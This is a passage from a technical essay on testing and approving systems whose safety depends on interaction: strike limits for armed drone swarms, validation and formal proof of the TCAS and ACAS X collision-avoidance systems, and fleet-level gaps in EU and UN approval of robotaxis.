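Pentagon policy also requires officials to accredit a simulation for a specific use, so a flight simulator accredited for one drone's navigation is not automatically acceptable as evidence about 100 drones sharing a radio channel. For the strike limit, accreditation should depend mainly on how accurately the simulator reproduces message delays and losses at full group size, and much less on how accurately it models airflow over a wing.

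Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real vehicles with simulated ones. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive one the people are simulated too. A team could fly eight real drones that receive messages from 92 simulated ones, to observe how real motors, sensors and software react to a large group. This costs much less than flying 100 drones and puts fewer people at risk. But if the simulated drones' messages reach the real ones over a separate link, the shared radio channel carries the traffic of only eight drones, and the trial would leave out the congestion that increases delays. Engineers could add transmitters that produce the missing traffic, or measure the radio network separately with 100 units on the ground.

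### Matching methods to problems

A table in the guidebook matches 29 methods to 15 challenges. The guidebook recommends formal verification for four of these challenges: requirements, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, and the adequacy of test coverage. It does not recommend formal verification for integration and interoperability, the challenge that covers systems acting together. A team that chose its methods from this table could conclude that formal verification is of little use for swarms.

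The table is too rough to support that conclusion. It does not match simulation to integration and interoperability either, although the guidebook discusses that use elsewhere and calls the ability to simulate many systems a key strength. That column also omits adversarial testing, a deliberate search for weaknesses, yet the attacks that Yao and colleagues found by such a search were failures of interaction.

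The table matches runtime assurance to integration. According to the Department of Defense, certification can rest on weaker evidence when a system has a validated monitor. But monitors on individual drones would be a poor reason to accept weaker evidence about the group, since those in the study by Kekatos and colleagues missed every violation.

Formal verification would quickly find the fault in the strike example. The model only has to include each drone's mode and the reports still in transit. With four drones, a model checker would return a short counterexample in which three drones strike and the fourth strikes before the third report arrives. The same sequence is possible in any larger group, because the additional drones may find nothing in that time. Simulation is therefore not needed to show that the fault exists, but simulation or a calculation is still useful for estimating how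 often it occurs.

A proof can also support a better design. If the ground crew loads three single-use permits onto three of the drones before launch, and a drone must use up a permit to strike, the swarm can never make more than three strikes, however many drones it has and however late their messages arrive. To prove this collective limit, engineers have to show separately that a drone never strikes without a permit, that it never uses one twice, and that the loading procedure issues exactly three. They can do most of this with one drone, which suits a directive written for single weapon systems.

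The design has two drawbacks: a drone without a permit must ignore any vehicle it finds, and a permit is lost if its holder crashes. Letting drones pass permits by radio would solve the first problem but could bring back the original fault. If the receiver's confirmation were lost, the sender might assume that the transfer had failed and keep its permit, leaving two drones with the same one. Drones could prevent this by always deleting a permit before sending it. If the message were then lost, the permit would be lost too, so the swarm might make fewer than three strikes but could not make more than three.

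## Aircraft collision avoidance

Regulators already approve aircraft collision avoidance systems by testing how they interact with each other. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Each aircraft's unit makes its own decision, so whether two aircraft miss each other depends on both units' decisions and how both pilots respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, are the only such systems that European rules currently mandate.

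### Choosing opposite directions

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. If another aircraft is closing fast enough, TCAS warns the pilot to look out for it, and then issues a resolution advisory such as "climb".

To choose a direction, the unit calculates the result of climbing and of descending. Suppose both aircraft are flying level, the other is 200 feet higher, and they will meet in 25 seconds. The standard model assumes that a pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft about 460 feet before they meet. Climbing would take it about 260 feet above the other aircraft and descending would take it about 660 feet below, so the unit chooses "descend".

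After choosing to descend, a unit sends the other aircraft's unit a message that rules out descending. If both units choose the same direction simultaneously, the one with the higher transponder address changes its choice. The addresses break the tie in the same way as permanent numbers for the two robots in the corridor. If both pilots comply, the aircraft pass about 1,120 feet apart.

ACAS X still coordinates directions in this way, but takes its advice from a table calculated in advance. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with stated probabilities. The model assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an alert. A computer uses these penalties to score every action in every state in the table, and in flight the unit interpolates between the nearest entries. ACAS Xa also uses the positions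 that aircraft broadcast, but relies on its own radio queries if the two sources disagree.

### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. These are too rare in real traffic to provide a test set, so engineers generate artificial encounters that resemble measured traffic. Kochenderfer (2008) describes a US model that uses radar data to estimate how features such as turns and climb rates occur together. It draws on far more data than earlier models did. Kochenderfer (2009) reports that the data grew from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 at 134.

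EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Engineers removed the effects of recorded TCAS advice from the tracks so that the artificial aircraft would not already be avoiding each other. They also set up the safety tests so that the aircraft in every artificial encounter passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally, which concentrated the runs on dangerous cases, as in rare-event simulation. The encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours. Simulating about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour took three months.

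The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it.

If 1,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system, and the system fails to prevent 12 of them and causes 4 new ones, the ratio is 16/1,000, or 1.6%. Testers report the unresolved and induced cases separately, because a system could lower the total while inducing more cases.

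In a 2009 evaluation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters and found a risk ratio of 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1 when both pilots followed its advice, compared with 1.61% for the previous version, 7.0. The ratios were almost identical, although engineers had created version 7.1 partly to correct a fault connected with a fatal collision.

### The advice that did not reverse

In January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, a controller confused two airliners' flight numbers and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS instructed that aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended, and they narrowly missed each other. In July 2002, a similar sequence over Überlingen in Germany killed 71 people. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 to descend, and they did so despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The Tupolev collided with a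 Boeing 757 that was also descending, as TCAS had instructed.

In both cases, the two units had correctly chosen opposite directions. Version 7.0 could reverse its advice when the other aircraft did not cooperate, but according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), it would not do so while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. Two aircraft descending side by side can stay that close until they meet. EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributory factor in both accidents. A timely "climb" instruction to the crew that was obeying TCAS might have prevented the collision.

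On the human side, controllers gave instructions that crews followed instead of TCAS. This was not simply disobedience, since German investigators of the Überlingen collision found the rules on using TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In assume-guarantee terms, each unit's advice was safe provided that the other pilot complied, but the procedures did not ensure this.

Before approval, Chludzinski (1999) examined about two million simulated encounters between TCAS-equipped aircraft, with the new reversal logic as one of the main subjects. But the fault occurs only when the aircraft stay almost level with each other while one pilot manoeuvres against the advice. This combination is rare, so even a large sample may contain few cases.

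Specialists had some warning, as EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes work on reversals from mid-2000 onwards. By mid-2002, researchers estimated that, 4.7 times per million flight hours, an aircraft would receive a late reversal while the other aircraft manoeuvred against its advice. This is thousands of times more frequent than the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although not every late reversal leads to a collision.

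Version 7.1 monitors whether aircraft are moving as advised and reverses the advice if they are not. MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates the proposal for this change to 2004, and a European regulation required version 7.1 in 2011, nine years after the Überlingen collision. FlightGlobal reports that researchers identified eight other events of this type in Europe over a five-year period.

The fix hardly affects the risk ratio when both pilots comply, because the fault arises when one does not. Testers therefore have to report results for non-compliant pilots separately, because the overall average can look good despite a serious fault.

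Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some pilots had misunderstood the old wording. In comments to EASA, the European aviation regulator, Boeing accepted the reversal fix but objected that "level off" could cause excessive manoeuvres and unnecessary further alerts.

### The approval figures for ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1, using criteria that a European research programme set in 2015. The table shows four of the criteria in the highest-priority group.

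| Measure | Threshold | Result for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Safety when pilots comply | Risk ratio at least 5% lower than with TCAS | 16–24% better |
| Safety when one pilot does not comply | Risk ratio at least 5% lower than with TCAS | About 47% better |
| Number of resolution advisories | At least 5% fewer than with TCAS | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | At least 95% | 85%, compared with 97% for TCAS |

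ACAS Xa therefore missed a threshold that had to be "absolutely satisfied" under the criteria. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting it, because the encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft closing very slowly and the safety simulations showed no resulting harm. EUROCONTROL also points out that the criteria were meant to guide development, not to decide deployment. These are good reasons, but the evaluators relaxed a supposedly fixed requirement after seeing the result, so the decision was partly a judgement.

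The simulations used simplified pilot models, which either responded in the standard way or not at all. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues argue that existing validation methods account for sensor noise and variation between pilots only to a limited extent.

There is also much less evidence about the tracking software than about the advice. Engineers tested tracking on tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent tracking-related faults in TCAS equipment that took more than a year to detect and correct, despite careful validation. It therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life.

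### Proving which advice is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied formal proof to the system while the FAA was still developing it. They first worked out safe regions, the positions and speeds from which a given instruction prevents a near mid-air collision.

Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot immediately obeys an instruction to climb at V, with acceleration a. After t seconds it has gained at least

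H(t) = at²/2 while it is accelerating, and H(t) = Vt − V²/2a afterwards.

A "climb" instruction is safe against an aircraft flying level if, at every time t, either |r − st| > 500 feet or h < H(t) − 100 feet. Here r is the initial horizontal distance between the two aircraft, s is their closing speed, h is the other aircraft's initial relative height, and H(t) is the height the pilot has gained by time t. With r = 10,000 feet and s = 500 feet per second, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from second 19 to second 21. A pilot climbing at 1,500 feet per minute has gained about 436 feet by second 19, so "climb" is safe if the other aircraft starts less than about 336 feet higher.

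The researchers then used a theorem prover to show that if every instruction meets this kind of condition, no near mid-air collision occurs, even if the system changes its advice any number of times. They extended the regions to cover delayed reactions, including a pilot who accelerates the wrong way before complying. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the theorem to show how a proof can carry over to an equivalent condition that is written differently.

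Each safe region reduces a question about all future paths to simple arithmetic, so the researchers could check all 648.6 billion combinations of states in the ACAS X table. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% were either safe or had no safe alternative. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion combinations, the table's advice failed the condition but different advice would have passed. These are percentages of table entries, many of which describe very unusual encounters, so they are not failure rates in flight.

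In one counterexample, an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute would have passed about 1,000 feet above another descending at the same rate. ACAS X told the pilot not to climb, and levelling off brought the two within 67 feet vertically about 22 seconds later. The developers traced the advice largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began improving that part of the system.

Some counterexamples to the safety of ACAS X's advice were tolerated because the system often avoids disturbing the pilot early and corrects its advice later. The first proof required each instruction to be safe even if it never changed. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted advice that a later instruction could make safe. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays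 and accelerations. The researchers turned some of these into test encounters for the developers, whose simulations had independently found one of the unexpected behaviours, so the two methods partly confirmed each other.

The proof assumes perfect position data and an unequipped second aircraft that flies in a straight line. The comparison covers the table's entries but not the values interpolated between them, and it omits the adjustments for coordinating with another unit. It therefore leaves out the interaction that failed at Überlingen, where two units coordinated but one pilot did not comply. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer relax one of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

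### From pairs of airliners to many drones

This way of testing suits airliners because nearly every encounter involves just two aircraft. EUROCONTROL reports that fewer than 1% of resolution advisories concern two other aircraft at once, and it had too few recorded cases to build a reliable model of them. For ACAS Xa, it ran no simulations with three or more aircraft and relied on the developers' tests. Testers also have decades of radar records of airliner traffic, and they can simulate both sides of an encounter because airliners follow one published standard.

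Dense drone traffic would weaken all of these conditions. If conflicts arise independently and 1% of them involve more than one other aircraft, ten times the traffic density would raise that share to about 10%, and fifty times to about 42%. Avoiding one drone could then create a conflict with another. ACAS Xa produced more vertical detours of over 300 feet than TCAS. EUROCONTROL expects these detours to trigger alerts on other aircraft only rarely, because a third aircraft is seldom close by, but that reasoning would not hold in a crowded delivery corridor.

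Recorded traffic data is also scarcer for drones than for crewed aircraft. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview*, its models of crewed aircraft are built from recorded tracks, but one of its drone models is not. Even good recordings would become outdated if a software update changed how thousands of drones fly.

Regulators can reduce conflicts through strategic deconfliction, which separates flight plans before take-off. Dynamic deconfliction changes the paths of drones already in the air. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing, a drone delivery company, and Robinson Helicopter disagree about the two approaches.

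The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight in the United States. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* explains that the August 2025 proposal also covers supporting services such as drone traffic management. More than half of the comments addressed right of way, including whether drones should have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December as the legal deadline and reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a transport official attributes part of the delay to concern about tying the rule to particular technologies.

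The European Union's U-space regulation has applied since January 2023. In airspace that a member state designates as U-space, a service provider must check that each planned drone flight does not cross another authorised flight in space and time. This check protects drones only while they keep to their plans. If wind or a fault pushes one off course, the provider supplies information about nearby traffic, and each operator must act to avoid a collision. The regulation does not prescribe a common avoidance logic like that of TCAS, so two operators could steer their drones in the same direction.

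## Approval and monitoring of self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars, unlike airliners, have no common system for coordinating how they avoid one another. Many countries approve them by type, which means an authority examines one design and the manufacturer may then build copies. This suits robotaxis (driverless taxis) less well than ordinary cars. An ordinary car's brakes work equally well however many other cars are on the road, but a company may run hundreds of identical robotaxis in one city with the same software, servers and support staff. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 cars. They operate in more than two dozen major cities, an average of roughly 300 cars per city.

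### The steps of an approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's procedure for approving self-driving vehicles. The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times of day in which the automated driving system should work. When the system reaches the edge of this domain, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest possible place. The car may move off again only after its own checks, a person on board or a remote operator confirms that the reason for stopping has gone. The remote operator may not drive the car, but may approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is standing still.

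Engineers then list the scenarios the car could meet in its domain. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, critical ones call for emergency action, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. The regulation contains a minimum list, and the manufacturer must generate the rest and document how it did so.

Some scenarios come with a numerical limit. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front. The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed difference, v. The self-driving car must avoid a crash if this time is above

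v/2β + ρ + τ/2.

Here β is the car's maximum braking, which the regulation assumes to be 6 metres per second squared. The reaction time ρ is 0.1 seconds, and the time τ that the brakes need to reach full force is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, the assumed braking is only 2.4 metres per second squared, and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

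This limit concerns the gap in front of the car, and whoever is behind has to cope with the sudden braking. In a separate test, the car follows a vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more. Both tests involve a single follower, so neither could reveal a disturbance that grows along a line of cars.

The manufacturer also submits a safety concept and a supporting hazard analysis, which together serve as a safety case, an assurance case for the vehicle. They must show that the system poses no more risk to occupants and other road users than manually driven vehicles do, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The European Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible overall target, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. The authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the engineers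 built what it describes.

An audit of the manufacturer's safety management system covers its procedures for design, testing, tracking failures and correcting them. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority also conducts or witnesses physical tests on a track and on public roads, because approval cannot be based on simulation alone. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must collect data on safety-relevant incidents, report them, and update the vehicles if necessary.

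### Rules and standards in late 2026

The EU regulation has been in force since September 2022. It covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Under exemptions for small series, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year across the Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical rules for automated valet parking so that this limit can be lifted for that use first. The limit slows a fleet's growth but does not cap the number of cars in one city, because all 1,500 could go to the same city each year.

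Worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles are close to taking effect. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules, one under each of two older treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections to the regulation under the 1958 agreement. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the parties object, or at least 13 of the 62. No manufacturer can hold an approval under it until it enters into force, which a UN official told AFP he expected to happen in January 2027.

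The drafts of the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This approach allows an authority to raise fleet-level questions, since nothing limits a safety case to a list of manoeuvres, but it also leaves much to the authority's judgement. A document to help authorities interpret the rules was still a draft in the spring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The FIA, a federation of motoring and motor sport organisations, welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations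 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The United States has no federal type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt a new global regulation in whole or in part, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot. The American vote in June therefore did not change federal law. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards could apply to innovative vehicle designs.

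US states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy them, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials tell a company to direct its fleet away from an area. It is one of the few rules that address a fleet as a whole. It works only if the company can still reach its cars and the cars can still move, which may not be the case during a failure that requires emergency services.

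Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It also makes licensed operators responsible for journeys without a user in charge. An operator's licence would be a natural place to set conditions for a whole fleet, such as how many cars each remote assistant may support. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

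Manufacturers also draw on voluntary standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate safety using scenarios, each built around one automated vehicle and the traffic near it. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 21448 already influences approvals in Europe, because the EU regulation requires its assessors to be competent in an early version of the standard.

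### One car among scripted neighbours

The EU regulation approves a "vehicle type", and its tests examine one vehicle of that type. Its definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. If a dispatch program sends 50 robotaxis down one narrow street at the end of a concert, the street may jam even if every car drives correctly. The dispatch decision that caused the jam lies outside the task that the authority tested.

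The test scenarios include other vehicles throughout, but the 2022 text does not require them to be automated. The European Commission allows testers to replace real traffic with soft targets and moving platforms. In one lane-change test, another vehicle starts moving into the same space as the self-driving car. If that vehicle follows a script and keeps moving into the space, the self-driving car only has to withdraw once.

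Two identical robotaxis could repeatedly back away and return at the same time, like the robots that keep backing out of the corridor. Random waiting times would usually prevent this, but the scripted test would not show whether the software uses them.

The 2026 amendment for valet parking goes further. It states that a moving object in the car park may be another fully automated vehicle, and it requires the system to avoid any negative effect on safety and traffic flow. This is close to a requirement on collective behaviour, because traffic flow depends on all the cars in the car park. In the junction test, however, another vehicle arrives at about the same time and then drives through, so the automated car passes the test by waiting. The test would not reveal a deadlock in which two automated cars each wait for the other.

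The 2022 regulation also requires tests to confirm that a car does not disrupt traffic, for example by "blocking the lane because of too many" minimal risk manoeuvres. The regulation does not define "too many", which depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a car makes one such stop every 200 hours and blocks a lane for ten minutes. A tester who drives it for 40 hours has an 82% chance of seeing no stops. But 300 of these cars driving in a city would block a lane once or twice an hour, even if they never affected one another.

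The regulation does not yet cover platoons, in which cars or lorries exchange data to drive close together. The European Commission omitted the common data format for platoons that mix makes from the 2022 text because standardisation was not finished.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

A simulator could put hundreds of copies of the same software on one map, which no test track can do. The EU regulation allows simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. An authority considers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended domain.

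The manufacturer must document every version, the data used to calibrate the models, the known limitations and the sources of uncertainty. It must also justify why the remaining difference between simulated and physical results is acceptable for the test's purpose. Engineers must be able to repeat exactly any simulation that uses randomness, which helps them investigate failures. A clumsily worded clause appears to prevent the authority from substituting its own view of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

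These requirements are sensible, but a simulator that meets them for one car may be unsuitable for a fleet. The European Commission distinguishes open-loop tests, in which the system drives through recorded traffic, from closed-loop tests, in which simulated objects respond to it. In recorded traffic, the other cars behave the same way whatever the tested car does, so the tested car and another car can never end up waiting for each other. A useful fleet simulation has to be closed-loop, and the other cars have to run the real driving software.

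It also has to include whatever the cars share. A close match between simulated and real braking provides no evidence about how long remote staff take to answer 500 requests, or whether a mobile network can carry 500 video streams. The credibility assessment is supposed to define the range of uses for which a simulator is valid. For claims about fleets, it should specify the number of cars and remote staff, and the condition of the network.

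WAM reports that the UN rules also require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" and manufacturers to combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads.

### Three fleet events in San Francisco

In June 2022, a group of robotaxis from Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, stopped together and blocked a San Francisco street. Cruise apologised for a problem that had made its cars cluster. Wired reported that cars had lost contact with a company server.

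In the summer of 2024, Waymo's robotaxis honked at one another at night in a San Francisco car park. Waymo explained that a new feature sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed towards one of its cars at low speed. The feature was useful in the city, but in the company's own car park the reversing vehicles were mostly other Waymo cars, so Waymo changed the software.

In December 2025, a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. A surge in requests delayed the replies, and some cars stood still in already congested streets. Waymo said it had designed the confirmation procedure for an earlier stage of its service and would adapt it to its larger fleet.

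Only the honking arose purely from decentralised interaction. Each car reacted to its neighbours through its own sensors, and none had to be faulty for the honking to occur. A car alone in the car park would not have honked, but two would have been enough to reveal the problem if one reversed towards the other.

The power cut exposed a shared dependency. The cars were all waiting for the same people, so they could stop without influencing each other. The Cruise event also seems to have begun with a shared dependency, the connection to the server. Interaction can then make such a stoppage worse, since each stationary car obstructs those behind it.

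Engineers have to run several cars together to find bad interactions, but to find shared dependencies they have to list everything the cars have in common and then cut off or overload each item. A test with two cars would have revealed the honking but almost certainly not the shortage of remote staff.

The EU regulation covers some of this, but only for individual cars. If a system depends on remote support, the scenarios must include failures of that support, and the authority must check critical cases such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator. A car that loses its connection and stops at the side of the road would pass, but if every car did this at once, they could keep fire engines out of a district.

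### When every car needs help

The result can depend sharply on fleet size. For example, if ten remote operators each take half a minute to answer a request, together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about every two hours, so even 800 cars send about seven requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car stop after every ten minutes of driving, send a request and wait for an operator to release it. The operators can release at most 20 cars a minute, so no more than 20 × 10 = 200 cars can be moving at any time, however large the fleet is.

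| Cars in the fleet | Moving | Stopped | Average stop per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | Half a minute |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 1,600 | 200 | 1,400 | 70 minutes |

The service copes well with up to about 210 cars. Beyond that, a queue forms and every additional car ends up standing in the street. The calculation leaves out random variation, which would cause some queues slightly below that number, and the traffic jams that stopped cars create. These numbers are invented and do not describe Waymo's staffing.

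Doubling the number of operators to 20 would only double the number of cars that could keep moving, to 400. Reducing the number of requests would probably cost less. If each car sent a request every 40 minutes instead of every ten, the original ten operators could keep all 800 moving. However, the cars would then cross more dark junctions without consulting an operator, so the company would need evidence that they do this safely.

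An authority could find this problem without a real power cut by asking how many requests the remote centre can answer each minute and how many the fleet would send in the worst case. Under the EU regulation, the authority may request additional scenarios within the operating domain, and a manufacturer can use simulation for cases that are hard to stage on a road. The wording therefore allows a fleet-sized overload test but does not require one.

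### What crash rates measure

The published evidence on robotaxis mostly concerns crashes per mile. In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found substantially lower rates of injury crashes. That distance is enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but it is only about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess fatal crashes.

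The EU regulation suggests a stricter target still, of one death per ten million hours of operation. To support this rate with 95% confidence, a system would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death. All 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States, driving 12 hours a day, would take about ten months to cover this, but they belong to different companies and run different software, so their hours cannot be pooled as evidence about any one system. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the target is also almost three times as strict as the 2013 US death rate for human drivers.

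Even an accurate crash rate would not measure the risk of a fleet-wide stoppage. A stationary robotaxi covers no miles and rarely hits anything, so a day-long stoppage of the whole fleet barely changes the rate. Suppose each car works 12 hours a day and one fault a year stops all of them for two hours. Each car would still be available for more than 99.9% of its working hours, even though the stopped cars had blocked hundreds of lanes at once.

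Some of the harm would also fall outside the EU definition of risk, which covers occupants and other road users. If stopped robotaxis delay an ambulance, the definition does not cover the patient waiting at home. A safety case could cover such people, but only if its author chose to include them.

Cars that share a server do not test it independently, so the natural trial for a fleet-wide stoppage is one day of service in one city. A company that operates in a city for a year without a stoppage has 365 trials, whether it has ten cars or a thousand. By the rule for clean runs, this record is compatible with a true rate of up to about three stoppages a year. If there was no power cut that year, the record provides almost no evidence about how the fleet would respond to one.

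### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they start with a few vehicles in a small area, expand as the results allow, and correct faults by software update. This is a strong reply for problems that are frequent and mild. The honking occurred night after night but injured nobody, and one update fixed it far faster than a mechanical recall would have.

The method is weaker for rare events whose effects depend on fleet size. Suppose a city has a large power cut every five years on average, and a company spends six months each at 100, 200 and 400 cars before it expands to 800. The chance of a power cut during those 18 months is about 26%. In the queueing example, however, a cut during the 100-car stage would cause no queue and might wrongly reassure the company. The problem would be clear only if a cut happened during the 400-car stage, and the chance of that is about 10%.

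All the cars also share software updates, so a faulty update can stop the whole fleet. Companies can limit this danger by updating a few cars first. That works for faults within one car, but it may miss faults that arise when updated cars interact. If 5% of the fleet has the new software, only about one in 400 meetings between its cars will involve two updated ones. Engineers could instead update all the cars in one small district, where they would meet each other often.

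After the power cut, Waymo could change its procedure within weeks, far faster than regulators change a rule. But the fault had already affected the public, and the company had kept a procedure from its early service while the fleet grew. Regulators could approve a fleet only up to a stated size and require a new check beyond it, as with an armed swarm.

Monitoring can provide evidence for such a check before anything serious happens. The European Commission requires each car to record its requests to remote operators, its minimal risk manoeuvres and its position, with times accurate to within one second. An authority could combine the records of a whole fleet to measure how many cars were stopped at once, on which streets, and how long they waited for help. The times are accurate enough for this purpose but too coarse to show which of two cars moved first at a junction.
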